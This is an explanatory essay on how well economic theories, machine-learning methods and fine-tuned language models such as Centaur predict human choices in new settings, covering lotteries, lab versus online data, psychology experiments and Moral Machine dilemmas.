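*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) studied certainty equivalents, the sure sums that people value as much as a lottery. For example, someone might value a 50% chance of $10 at $4. The data came from 14 papers and covered 44 subject pools, or groups of participants. One paper supplied 30 of the pools, each from a different country. The pools had about 2,750 answers on average, and the smallest had 72. Every lottery had two possible prizes, so a model had to predict a dollar value from two sums of money and a probability.

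The comparison covered two economic models and two theory-free methods. Expected utility theory had one parameter, which sets how quickly extra money loses its value. Cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory, had four, which set how people value gains and losses and how they weight probabilities. The theory-free methods were a random forest and kernel regression, which forecasts the answer to a new lottery mainly from the answers to similar ones.

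When tested on held-out data from the same pool, both theory-free methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 pools. The margin was small. On average, cumulative prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the forest's, and expected utility theory's was 21% larger. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) gives other examples where machine learning now predicts better than classic economic models, including bargaining and people's future jobs and wages.

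Andrews and colleagues then fitted each method to one pool and used it, unchanged, to predict another. This resembles the generalization criterion, except that they ran all 1,892 ordered pairs of pools, so no one could choose a test that suited a favorite model. They used three measures:

- Transfer error is the typical size of a model's mistakes in the new pool, in dollars.
- Normalized transfer error divides the transfer error by the smallest error that any of the methods achieves when fitted to the new pool itself.
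- Transfer deterioration divides the transfer error by the error that the same model achieves when fitted to the new pool.

In an invented example, a model fitted to answers from Peru misses the answers from Poland by $6. If fitted to the Polish answers, the same model would miss by $5 and the best of the methods by $4. The transfer error is $6, the normalized transfer error is 6/4 = 1.5, and the transfer deterioration is 6/5 = 1.2. Even the best method misses by $4 because Polish participants name different sums for the same lottery.

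A forecaster can use normalized error to choose a model for a setting where she has no data, and deterioration to estimate how much she would gain by collecting some. A model that predicts equally badly everywhere has a deterioration close to 1, because refitting it to new data would not help.

The table gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile across all pairs of pools.

| Method | Transfer error | Normalized transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
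|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility theory | $2.56 to $16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | $2.46 to $15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | $2.71 to $31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | $2.75 to $33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The lower ends of the ranges are almost the same, but the upper ends are very different. The forest beat cumulative prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, though rarely by much. It sometimes lost badly, and in the worst pair its error was nearly 33 times as large. Expected utility theory had the largest average error of the four within pools but the lowest upper end on both ratios. A hospital that picked its model by a held-out test would have picked one of the two most likely to fail badly elsewhere. Andrews and colleagues also tried tuning the theory-free methods with held-out tests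 within the training pool, but the tuned methods transferred worse than those left at their default settings.

These ranges can also serve as forecasts for a pool that nobody has studied. If the next pool comes from the same source as the 44, its error will fall inside the range with a probability of at least

$$2 \times 0.95 \times \frac{43}{45} - 1 \approx 0.81$$

where the factor 43/45 allows for the fact that the new pool is missing from the data. Because the ranges overlap, they don't guarantee that a theory will win in any particular pool.

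Andrews and colleagues also checked what would happen if some types of pool were more common in future than in their collection. However large they made this difference, the worst case for cumulative prospect theory was better than the worst case for the forest. This strengthens the result, but the check only changes the mix of pool types already collected. It doesn't cover a new type of pool, and the hospital's first survey on pig kidneys might be one.

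### New lotteries or new people

Flexible methods may transfer poorly because they learn quirks of one subject pool that other pools don't share. For example, homes whose address ends in 8 sell for more in neighborhoods with many Chinese residents, and a flexible method could learn a similar preference for certain digits in prizes.

Andrews and colleagues doubted that this was the full explanation, partly because cumulative prospect theory is itself flexible enough to approximate many patterns of answers. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) describes a way to measure such flexibility by generating artificial patterns of certainty equivalents, letting each method learn from a sample of lotteries, and checking how well it predicts the certainty equivalents of the other lotteries. The better a method does on these artificial patterns, the less we can learn about people from its fit to real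 answers.

The paper with 30 countries provided better evidence. Participants in 29 of the countries valued the same 27 lotteries, and those in the other valued 23 of them. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis with only these pools, the ranges of transfer error for the four methods were indistinguishable. People in different countries valued the lotteries differently, so the best fit to one country was not the best fit to another, but this hurt every method equally. The forest did worse only when the lotteries also changed.

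The researchers explain this with a small example. Suppose the only training data show that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A single decision tree learns to predict $3. In expected utility theory, $x$ dollars are worth $x^a$, and fitting the theory means finding the $a$ that makes $3^a$ equal to half of $10^a$, which is about 0.576. If people in another pool value the same lottery at $4, both methods forecast $3 and miss by $1.

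Now suppose a pool faces a different lottery, which pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The tree has only one answer, so it forecasts $3 and misses by $8. Expected utility theory forecasts

$$\left(0.1 \times 20^{0.576} + 0.9 \times 10^{0.576}\right)^{1/0.576} \approx 10.9$$

The theory does well here largely because its forecasts always fall between the two prizes, whereas the tree can forecast $3 for a lottery that pays at least $10. Training the tree to predict how far the sum falls between the prizes would easily fix this. In the training data $3 is 30% of the way from $0 to $10, so the retrained tree would forecast $13 for the new lottery and miss by $2. Some of the gap between theories and theory-free methods may therefore come from simple facts like this one, which need little psychology.

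Andrews and colleagues tested their explanation by predicting the ratio of the forest's error to that of cumulative prospect theory. They used only descriptions of the lotteries in the two pools, not people's answers. Guessing the same ratio every time gave an average squared error of 2.57. Using the descriptions reduced this error to 0.76, so most of the difference in performance depended on which lotteries the pools contained.

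The clearest warning sign was a training pool in which the larger prize never varied. The predicted ratio was 5.47 when the training data came from one of the three such pools, and 1.43 otherwise. One pool in the collection has answers about only one lottery, so a forest fitted to it would predict the same sum for every lottery.

More varied training data also helped. The forest's range shrank considerably when the researchers trained on three pools at a time, although the theories still transferred better. This is consistent with Busemeyer and Wang's finding that the polynomial beat the principled curve once the data covered every level of utility.

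The hospital can look for the same warning sign without surveying anyone, by comparing the description of Anna with the descriptions in its old surveys. No earlier patient had a pig kidney, so a theory-free predictor will probably do badly. The points equation will probably do badly too, because it has no term for a pig kidney. Prospect theory has an advantage with lotteries because it uses one curve for all sums of money, so answers about $10 help it predict answers about $20.

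### Laboratory choices and online choices

The other change, in how people respond, caused problems for models trained on choices13k, the large online data set that Bourgin and colleagues introduced. Tobias Thomas and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*. They reasoned that a model trained on people's choices in more than 13,000 gambles should also predict choices in the much smaller laboratory data set from the 2015 contest. The online experiment's designers had kept its interface and structure as close to the contest's as possible.

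Thomas and colleagues trained models on one data set and tested them on both. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, on gambles held out of the training data.

| Model | Laboratory gambles | Online gambles |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST, fitted to laboratory choices | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Random forest, laboratory choices | 10.5 | 13.3 |
| Neural network, BEAST then laboratory choices | 7.3 | 16.6 |
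| Neural network, BEAST then online choices | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Neural network, online choices only | 13.9 | 11.4 |

Every model did better on the kind of data it had learned from. The network that learned from laboratory choices was the most accurate model for the laboratory and the least accurate for the online gambles. BEAST did almost as badly there, although it is a theory and not a flexible method. This agrees with the result for the 30 countries, since a theory fitted to one group's behavior has no special way to anticipate a different group's. The random forest lost the least, probably because it averages many trees and so rarely makes an extreme forecast. (It also had inputs taken from psychology, so it was not theory-free.)

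A larger training set did not make up for the difference either. A network trained on thousands of online gambles had a larger error in the laboratory than BEAST, which was fitted to 90 problems. Pretraining the network on BEAST's forecasts reduced that error from 13.9 to 11.7 points. This gain may not come from BEAST's theory, because BEAST's parameters were fitted to laboratory choices and its forecasts therefore carried indirect information about the kind of data the network was going to predict.

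Few gambles appear in both data sets, so the researchers examined where the laboratory-trained and online-trained networks disagreed instead of comparing people's choices directly. The payoffs and probabilities alone explained 12% of the variation in the networks' disagreement. Adding simple quantities such as the difference in expected value raised this to 49%, and features from psychological research raised it to 58%. The most informative features all measured how much better one option was than the other. When one option was clearly better, the laboratory-trained network predicted that nearly everyone would take it, while the online-trained network predicted a smaller majority.

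The disagreement was easiest to see where one gamble stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach every possible amount of money and more likely to reach some. Thomas and colleagues give this example:

| Chance of winning at least | $12 | $14 | $90 | $96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Option B | 100% | 90% | 90% | 85% |

When one option dominates the other, nobody who wants more money has a reason to choose the dominated one. In 95% of such cases in the laboratory data, between 84% and 100% of people chose the dominating option. In the online data, the range was 62% to 97%.

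The researchers suspected that the online participants were choosing more randomly, and built a model of this with two parameters. One is the share of participants who guess, which they estimated at 27.6%. The other makes everyone else less decisive by multiplying the log-odds of their choice by 0.62. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of choosing an option divided by the chance of not choosing it.) Suppose the laboratory-trained network forecasts that 95% of people will choose A. The log-odds are 2.94, which shrink to 1.84 and correspond to 86%. Adding the people who guess gives

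$$0.724 \times 86\% + 0.276 \times 50\% \approx 76\%$$

With this adjustment, the laboratory-trained network's error on the online gambles fell from 16.6 to 12.4 points, closing more than half of the gap between it and a network trained on the online data. Its error on the laboratory gambles rose from 7.3 to 12.0 points.

### Was the prediction wrong or the data?

The noise model gives some support to the view that the models were fine and the online data were bad. With only two parameters, it recovered most of the lost accuracy, so much of what the network had learned about gambles in the laboratory must also hold online. Neither adjustment can change which option the majority is predicted to prefer, because both only pull a forecast towards 50%. The noise therefore does no harm if the hospital just wants to know whom most people would choose.

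The adjustment explains the laboratory network's failure, but the network could not have made the adjusted forecasts in advance, because Thomas and colleagues estimated the two parameters from the online choices. Forecasters who apply a model to a new group need some data from that group to find out how consistently its members choose, although a small amount may be enough to estimate two parameters.

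The data also can't show whether a quarter of the online participants were guessing or every participant guessed a quarter of the time, because they record only the share of people who chose each option. The two groups differed in other ways too, since the laboratory participants were students in Israel who made 25 choices in each problem, while the online participants were workers in the United States who made 10. Laboratory data are not necessarily better. Thomas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis with pessimistic conclusions about data from online workers, but also evidence that laboratory participants often fail to follow instructions and that online workers did better than laboratory participants on one attention check.

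The finding is more of a problem for the theory that Peterson and colleagues discovered in the online data. Whenever one gamble dominates the other, as in 16% of the gambles in choices13k, their model predicts the choice with a fixed probability learned from the data. That probability reflects how often these particular workers chose the better option, and the laboratory data suggest that it would be too low for other people. Peterson and colleagues had tested their model on participants from another online service, but this could not show whether people behave differently in a laboratory. Their claim to have beaten earlier theories is well supported for online participants, but less so for people in general.

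Whether the noise counts as an error depends on what the forecaster is trying to predict. Suppose 90% of the public would choose patient A over patient B if they paid attention, but 27.6% of respondents to an online survey answer at random. About 79% of respondents will then choose patient A. A model trained on earlier online surveys would correctly forecast 79%, but if the hospital relied on that forecast, it would underestimate the public's agreement by 11 points. A model that forecast 90% would score worse on the survey but be closer to what the hospital wants to know.

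### Hybrids in unfamiliar experiments

Plonsky and colleagues reported in 2025 that BEAST-GB predicts choices in experimental contexts absent from its training data better than "direct empirical generalization", a phrase that most naturally means using people's choices in one experiment as the forecast for another. For example, if 60% of participants accepted a gamble in one laboratory, the forecast for the next laboratory is also 60%.

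A model can predict a new group's choices better than an earlier group's choices do, because the share of people choosing an option in a small group is partly chance. In the 2018 contest, BEAST-GB's forecasts were as useful as watching about 24 people choose. Beating direct generalization is therefore a real achievement, but it doesn't show that the model can predict how a new group will differ. A model whose inputs describe only the gamble can't predict that the next participants will pay less attention.

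The result is still the best evidence that a hybrid model can keep a theory's advantage in transfer while correcting the theory's mistakes. But it comes from the model's own builders, and all the experiments involved choices between lotteries. Plonsky and colleagues had earlier shown that their method for building hybrids works on another kind of task. For each of two data sets on games in which players move in turn, they combined a random forest with a theory published before the test data existed. Both hybrids predicted better than their theories alone, and one beat every entry in the contest that produced its data. Each hybrid learned from data on the new task, however, so this doesn't show that a model fitted to lotteries could predict games.

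*Teaching Economics to the Machines* applies the same idea to market prices. It describes a neural network that learns first from artificial data generated by an economic model and then from real data, much as Bourgin and colleagues trained their networks on BEAST. The network priced options (contracts giving the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price) substantially better than either the economic model or purely data-driven methods. The economic model can help even if it is partly wrong, because the real data can correct it. Since the test concerned prices rather than individual choices, it supports the general method more than any claim about human judgment.

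Lotteries described in words are a harder test of whether a theory generalizes. BEAST can't forecast who will buy a ticket that "will probably pay a small amount, but could pay a lot", because its calculations need payoffs and probabilities. Someone first has to decide what people take "probably" and "a lot" to mean, and BEAST doesn't provide a way to do that. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) uses a data set called TextualChoices-1K to compare ways around this problem. One is to fit a language model directly to people's choices between lotteries described in words. Another is to train the model first on 20,000 artificial choices between numerical lotteries, with BEAST's forecasts as the answers. The paper also tests language models prompted to act as participants, with "personalities" based on the tendencies in BEAST.

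Training on numerical lotteries first can help only if people treat "probably" roughly as they treat some number, such as 70%. If words affect people differently than numbers do, for instance because a vague description makes them suspicious, BEAST's forecasts could make the model less accurate. The same problem could arise whenever a hybrid model is applied to a new format, because its theory was written for the old one.

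If the hospital surveys the public about pig kidneys, both the participants and the cases will be new. The survey should therefore include some of the old pairs of patients. If the new participants answer those pairs as the earlier ones did, the hospital can attribute any surprise in the answers about the new cases to the pig kidney. Otherwise, it will know that the participants differ too.

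## Do language models fitted to human behavior predict experiments they have not seen?

Unlike BEAST or the points equation, a language model can read the whole story of Anna and Ben. Researchers have fitted several language models to records of human behavior and tested them on experiments not in those records. Fitting usually helps, but in a 2026 comparison only three of fourteen fitted models beat a strong unfitted model.

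### Building Centaur

Centaur is the best-known of these models. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues first wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). This collection, Psych-101, covers about 60,000 people, and each document records one participant's whole session. In a slot machine experiment, for example, the text gives the goal of winning points, then records that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and got nothing, and so on. The researchers included only experiments with public data that they could put into words without losing much information.

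They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, that is, continued training it on the new text. They kept its 70 billion parameters fixed, added new ones equal to 0.15% of that number, and trained only these. The training penalized errors only in predicting the participants' responses, not the instructions.

*Not Even Wrong* points out that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data, which would normally suggest that it could memorize them all. But fitting added only about ten of those parameters per choice. The rest hold what Llama had already learned from ordinary text, which a fitted language model can use to predict an unfamiliar experiment.

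### How researchers score the forecasts

Centaur gives a probability to each possible response. Researchers score it by the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the response the participant actually made. Suppose a participant makes three choices between two slot machines, and the model had given the machines she chose probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%. Then

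$$\text{NLL} = \frac{-\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.6 - \ln 0.4}{3} \approx \frac{0.22 + 0.51 + 0.92}{3} = 0.55$$

Lower scores are better. A model that always guesses 50% scores 0.69 on choices between two options. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, since a model that gives 1% to what the participant did scores 4.6 on that choice. Turning a score back into a probability makes it easier to read. A score of 0.55 is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of 58%.

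### New participants, new stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with untuned Llama and with cognitive models, behavioral theories that psychologists wrote for particular tasks. They tested the models first on participants held out of the training data, then on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the NLL for each test. Scores in different rows are not comparable because the number of possible responses varies.

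| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the cognitive models did in all but one experiment. Its average score is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of 64%, against 57% for the cognitive models. The comparison somewhat favored Centaur. All the models used a participant's earlier choices to predict the next one, but each cognitive model had a single set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur could pick up the participant's habits from those choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists normally fit such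 models to each person separately.

The new cover story was for the two-step task, which tests whether people plan ahead. In the usual version, participants choose between two spaceships and look for treasure on the planet where they land. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally to the other one. Suppose a ship makes one of its rare trips and the participant finds treasure. Someone who repeats rewarded choices will take the same ship again, while someone who plans will switch to the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet. The new version replaced the ships with magic carpets and the treasure hunt with rubbing lamps for coins, according to sample text in University of Edinburgh lecture slides. Centaur's advantage on the new version was almost as large as on familiar experiments, so it had learned more than a connection between spaceships and certain choices.

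The test with three slot machines changed the structure of the task. The cognitive model, with parameters from an experiment with two machines, did barely better than random guessing among three options, which scores 1.10. Centaur did much better. However, Psych-101 includes experiments with two machines and others with more than three, so a choice among three machines was new to Centaur but within the range it had seen.

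Logical reasoning was further from the training data, because Binz and colleagues had excluded every experiment on it from Psych-101. The questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers, and a guess among five scores 1.61. Fine-tuning improved the score, but unless the average includes other kinds of response, Centaur still did no better than guessing. This is a weaker result than the phrase "generalizes to entirely new domains" suggests.

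Centaur predicted behavior in six more experiments of kinds not included in Psych-101, such as economic games and moral decisions. Smaller or untuned models did so less consistently.

### Unseen experiments in Psych-201

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced a later collection, Psych-201, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. It covers about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. On Psych-201 tasks that Centaur had not trained on, fine-tuning improved the forecasts by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The gain is modest, but this test covers more kinds of experiment than the earlier ones did.

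*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) examines how much of this depends on model size. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. They tested the models on new participants in the Psych-101 experiments and on 18 Psych-201 experiments that none of the models had trained on. The table compares them with Qwen3-14B, the untuned model that did best on Psych-101. The range in the table covers the eight models that allow a fair comparison of size.

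| | New participants in Psych-101 | Unseen experiments in Psych-201 |
|---|---|---|
| NLL of eight fine-tuned models | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
| NLL of untuned Qwen3-14B | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Fine-tuned models that beat it, out of 14 | 14 | 3 |

On familiar experiments, model size hardly mattered, and fine-tuning mattered about ten times as much. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match a version of Centaur with 70 billion. On unseen experiments, the larger models were clearly better, and most of the fine-tuned models predicted less accurately than a large model that was pretrained on text but not fine-tuned. A forecaster who compared the models on held-out participants would have seen almost no reason to prefer the larger ones. Held-out tests encouraged a similar mistake with lotteries.

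More data of the same kind would make little difference. Each time Oh and Gobet doubled the number of participants, the gain was smaller. They suspect that more kinds of experiment would help more, but they did not test this, because every dataset they used included all 160 experiments. Nobody has published scores for cognitive models on Psych-201, so we don't know whether a behavioral theory would have done better.

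Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant by training it further to follow requests or solve problems correctly. In their 2026 study, Binz and colleagues found that this training made models worse at predicting people in every family they tested. The loss was small, around a tenth of a standard deviation, but it grew from 0.02 in one generation of Qwen models to 0.16 in a later one. They plausibly suggest that training a model to give correct answers removes some of the human errors it had learned. A hospital that asks a commercial chatbot how the public will judge Anna is therefore probably using the less suitable kind of model.

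### Does the model use the task?

As with the card games, a model can predict a participant's next choice from her earlier ones without understanding the experiment. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in those earlier choices. In some experiments, Centaur beat the cognitive models even without a description of the task. In others, it did worse than the cognitive models when it was not given the earlier choices.

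Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the participants' choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when only the choices remained. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues.

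The test with the false instruction is weaker than it looks, because the rest of the document showed participants choosing other letters. A sensible reader would have concluded that they were not following the order. Centaur is meant to predict what participants do, so answering J would have been wrong. Centaur also did better with the original text than with any altered version, so it made some use of the instructions. An outside commentator told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that four tasks don't refute the research program but do "shift the burden of proof" onto its supporters.

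Oh and Gobet took up that burden with 27 experiments and their own smaller models. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives when part of the text is missing:

$$R = \frac{\text{NLL}_{\text{guess}} - \text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{NLL}_{\text{guess}} - \text{NLL}_{\text{full}}}$$

If guessing scores 0.69, the full text 0.44 and the text without instructions 0.48, then *R* is 0.21/0.25, or 84%, which is also the average they found when they removed the instructions. They then replaced the details of what participants saw and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". *R* fell to −12%, slightly worse than guessing, and to −26% when they kept only the choices. So the models depended heavily on the content of the experiment, and Xie and Zhu's result does not hold for most tasks.

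These figures probably overstate the point a little, since the models may have failed partly because they had never trained on such vague text. A cleaner test would train a new model on the choices alone. But Oh and Gobet have a second piece of evidence, which comes from shuffling the order of people's earlier judgments. In one experiment people judged which of three objects was the odd one out. The sets of objects were unrelated, so the order carried no information, and shuffling barely changed the fine-tuned models' forecasts. In another experiment each offer depended on the previous answer, and shuffling did change the forecasts.

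This is somewhat reassuring for the hospital, since the facts about Anna are content rather than instructions. But the models learned to use content in experiments where they had thousands of examples of how people use it.

### Running without a participant

All the scores so far come from predicting one choice at a time, after the model has read what the participant actually did up to that point. Researchers can also have the model generate a whole session, so that before each choice it reads its own earlier choices instead of a participant's. Errors then build up, much as they do in the long-term forecasts of card games.

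Binz and colleagues ran this test on three tasks in 2025 and thought Centaur passed. In the horizon task, participants make four instructed choices between two slot machines, then either one or six free choices. With six, it is worth trying the less familiar machine early. Centaur's average reward was 54.1 and people's was 52.8, and the researchers found that both explored a similar amount. In another task, participants predicted the moves of either people or an artificial agent in economic games. Centaur was right 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about the agent. The original participants also predicted people better than the agent.

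Namazova and colleagues also ran the horizon task and reached the opposite conclusion. In their runs, Centaur did not respond to the number of free choices as people do, and it did not choose the better machine more often as the choices went on. The groups may disagree partly because they measured different things, since a model can match people's average reward without matching the pattern of choices behind it.

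They also tested a task in which one machine pays 80% of the time and another 20%, until the odds switch without warning after 50 choices. People notice after a few trials and change machines. Some of Centaur's runs never changed, and others seemed to choose at random. A model that always forecasts a repeat of the last choice would predict people's next choices well, missing only a few around the switch, but if it had to generate its own choices, it would repeat the first one forever.

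The evidence from the switch task is limited because Namazova and colleagues compared one-step forecasts with choices simulated by a standard learning model, not with people's choices. Centaur had also trained on a version with several switches, whereas the test had one. But on a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people do, and the cognitive model predicted people's choices better and behaved more like them.

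The hospital's survey has only one question about Anna, so errors can't build up. It also has no earlier choices for the model to read, whereas participants' records helped Centaur in most of its tests.

### Forecasting whole experiments

Social scientists often want to know the effect of a treatment, such as how much a leaflet changes people's answers, rather than what one person will do next. Unpublished results are a better test of whether a language model can predict these effects, because it may have read the published ones. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), researchers showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative strength of effects across many social-science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*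 (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and two colleagues, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*.

This is probably the most encouraging result for the hospital, because GPT-4 did not have each participant's earlier choices. But the hospital might need to know more than the direction and relative strength of effects. Suppose three leaflets explaining pig kidneys raise support for Anna by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points. A model that forecasts 3, 6 and 12 points gets the direction and order right, but the hospital might print a leaflet that does almost nothing because of the forecast. Work on economic field experiments has also found that models are less reliable where gender, ethnicity or social norms are involved, and kidney allocation touches on all of these.

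Fitting a model to earlier experiments also helps it predict new ones. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies the model had not seen, its predicted distributions of answers were 26% closer to people's than before fine-tuning, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. These studies came from the same pool of open social-science experiments as the training studies, so they differed more in topic and question than in type.

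### Digital twins

Some researchers hope to build a digital twin, a model that answers as one particular person would. The simplest method is to put facts about the person before the question. Binz and colleagues (2026) wrote these facts as a short interview covering age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores, where available. The interview made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that person's responses, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. The effect was just as small in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter.

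Earlier work had found that such descriptions make a model's answers more realistic for a whole population. The two findings are compatible. If varied descriptions lead a model to give more varied answers, the overall spread of answers may look right even though the model has matched answers to the wrong people.

The test may have been hard to pass because the models already had the person's earlier responses from the same session, which are more informative about her than her age. An interview about her views on illness and fairness might also be more useful than a list of facts. But as Oh and Gobet point out, Psych-201 can't show whether what a model learns about someone in one experiment helps predict her responses in another, because no participant appears in more than one.

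The hospital wants to know what share of the public would choose Anna, so it doesn't need a model of any one respondent. A family deciding for an unconscious patient would need a model of that patient, and one that accurately predicts the population would help them very little.

### An outside predictor or a partial simulator?

Many cognitive scientists object to Centaur however accurate it is, because they want to understand the mind. Olivia Guest told The New York Times (2025) that prediction was "a red herring" here, because no theory of cognition went into the model. Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet provide a new theory of the mind, at least "not out of the box".

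The hospital needs a forecast, not a theory, but the objection still matters because a theory can rule out some behavior. *Not Even Wrong* points out that no serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, whereas Centaur could probably learn to predict this if its data contained it. A good fit is therefore a weaker reason to trust Centaur, or any other very flexible method, on a case no one has checked.

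Binz and colleagues showed that a predictor can nevertheless help to produce a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had approved them. The researchers used a language model to generate an explanation from the data, which was that people count the approvals and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, and in all of them people had picked the product that had fewer approvals but was approved by the more reliable expert. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the new formula fitted as well as Centaur did (an AIC of 71.7 against 72.5). The method resembles the one that produced the new theory of gambles from a neural network, but this experiment had fewer than 100 participants.

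Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, make a more basic objection to the idea that Centaur covers many domains. They imagine a demon that can describe exactly what an agent does in any experiment, including the procedure it follows, and check whether two descriptions match. People do different things when they learn how a slot machine pays out and when they memorize words. Centaur always reads a text and produces the next piece of it, so the demon's descriptions of Centaur match for all 12,720 pairs of Psych-101 experiments. On this view, Centaur predicts how a story about a participant continues and never takes part in an experiment itself.

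This is a fair description, but it doesn't settle whether Centaur simulates. Someone finishing a story about a chess player may have to choose a move for her, so continuing a story can include making a character's decision. The demon's description is also very coarse, like describing everything a person does as the firing of neurons. The answer depends on whether the steps inside the network resemble the steps in a respondent's thinking.

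The evidence on those steps is mixed. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain activity in the two-step task better than untuned Llama's did, although the critics consider claims based on this match serious overreach. Centaur also reproduced the human mixture of planners and repeaters in that task, but *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* notes that it has no explicit mechanism for planning the first choice. In their own tests, Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

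These differences would rule out a full simulator of the mind. They are weaker evidence against a partial one, because a judgment about Anna hardly depends on how many digits a respondent can remember. A system might share only people's way of reasoning, and that is all simulation in Heal's sense requires.

In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) suggest that researchers first check how a model does in the conditions designed to tell two theories apart, because a high average score can hide failure there. They also suggest comparing models that differ in only one respect, to find out what a human-like result depends on. Asking a model to write out its reasoning is less helpful, because its explanation can misrepresent what produced the answer.

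A useful test for the hospital would start with a quirk in human judgment that no one has yet described. Researchers could run a new survey on kidneys, keep the results private, and see whether the model reproduces the quirk. The model might still have picked it up from the way people write, and the quirk might have a different cause in the model than in people, so researchers would also have to look inside the network. If respondents judge Anna partly by how badly she needs the kidney, a simulator should contain something that works as an estimate of her need. Raising that estimate inside the network should change the forecast about as much as news of her worsening health changes respondents' judgments.

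## Can moral judgments on new dilemmas be predicted?

Forecasts of the average moral judgment can be accurate when a new dilemma resembles ones people have already judged. But they can be badly wrong when a small change in wording alters the dilemma's meaning, even if the forecaster matched people almost perfectly on the original wording. Forecasts of individual judgments are also limited because people disagree about moral dilemmas and sometimes change their own answers.

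### Forty million choices about a driverless car

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which participants decide who a driverless car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. It collected about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries. All its dilemmas use the same twenty kinds of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog, and vary whether pedestrians are crossing legally and whether the car must swerve to spare them. These elements combine into millions of different dilemmas.

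Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the 15.2 million choices between two groups of pedestrians. They started from a simple moral theory that works much like the hospital's points equation:

$$v_{\text{side}} = \sum_i u_i l_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m$$

Here $l_i$ is the number of characters of type *i* on one side of the road, and $u_i$ is the number of points for each. The second sum covers moral rules. In it, $f_m$ is 1 if rule *m* applies to that side and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_m$ is the number of points the rule adds or subtracts. A side loses points if saving it means swerving, or if its pedestrians are crossing illegally. The formula that the hospital uses for Anna and Ben then turns the two sides' totals into a probability.

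Agrawal and colleagues also trained a neural network on the same facts, without requiring that a character be worth the same on both sides or that points add up. The theory has 22 adjustable numbers and the network has more than 3,000. As with gambles, the theory predicted better when data were scarce and the network predicted better when they were plentiful. The network's lead meant that the theory was missing something, which the researchers wanted to identify.

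The obvious way to find out is to look at the dilemmas where the theory is furthest from people's answers. But some of those answers are flukes. In the worst case, the car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side, and more than 99% of the 649 participants chose to kill the people. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% did. If *f* is the true share of people who would choose an option, *g* the theory's forecast, *y* the observed share and σ² the variance of the noise, then

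$$E\left[(y-g)^2\right] = E\left[(f-g)^2\right] + \sigma^2$$

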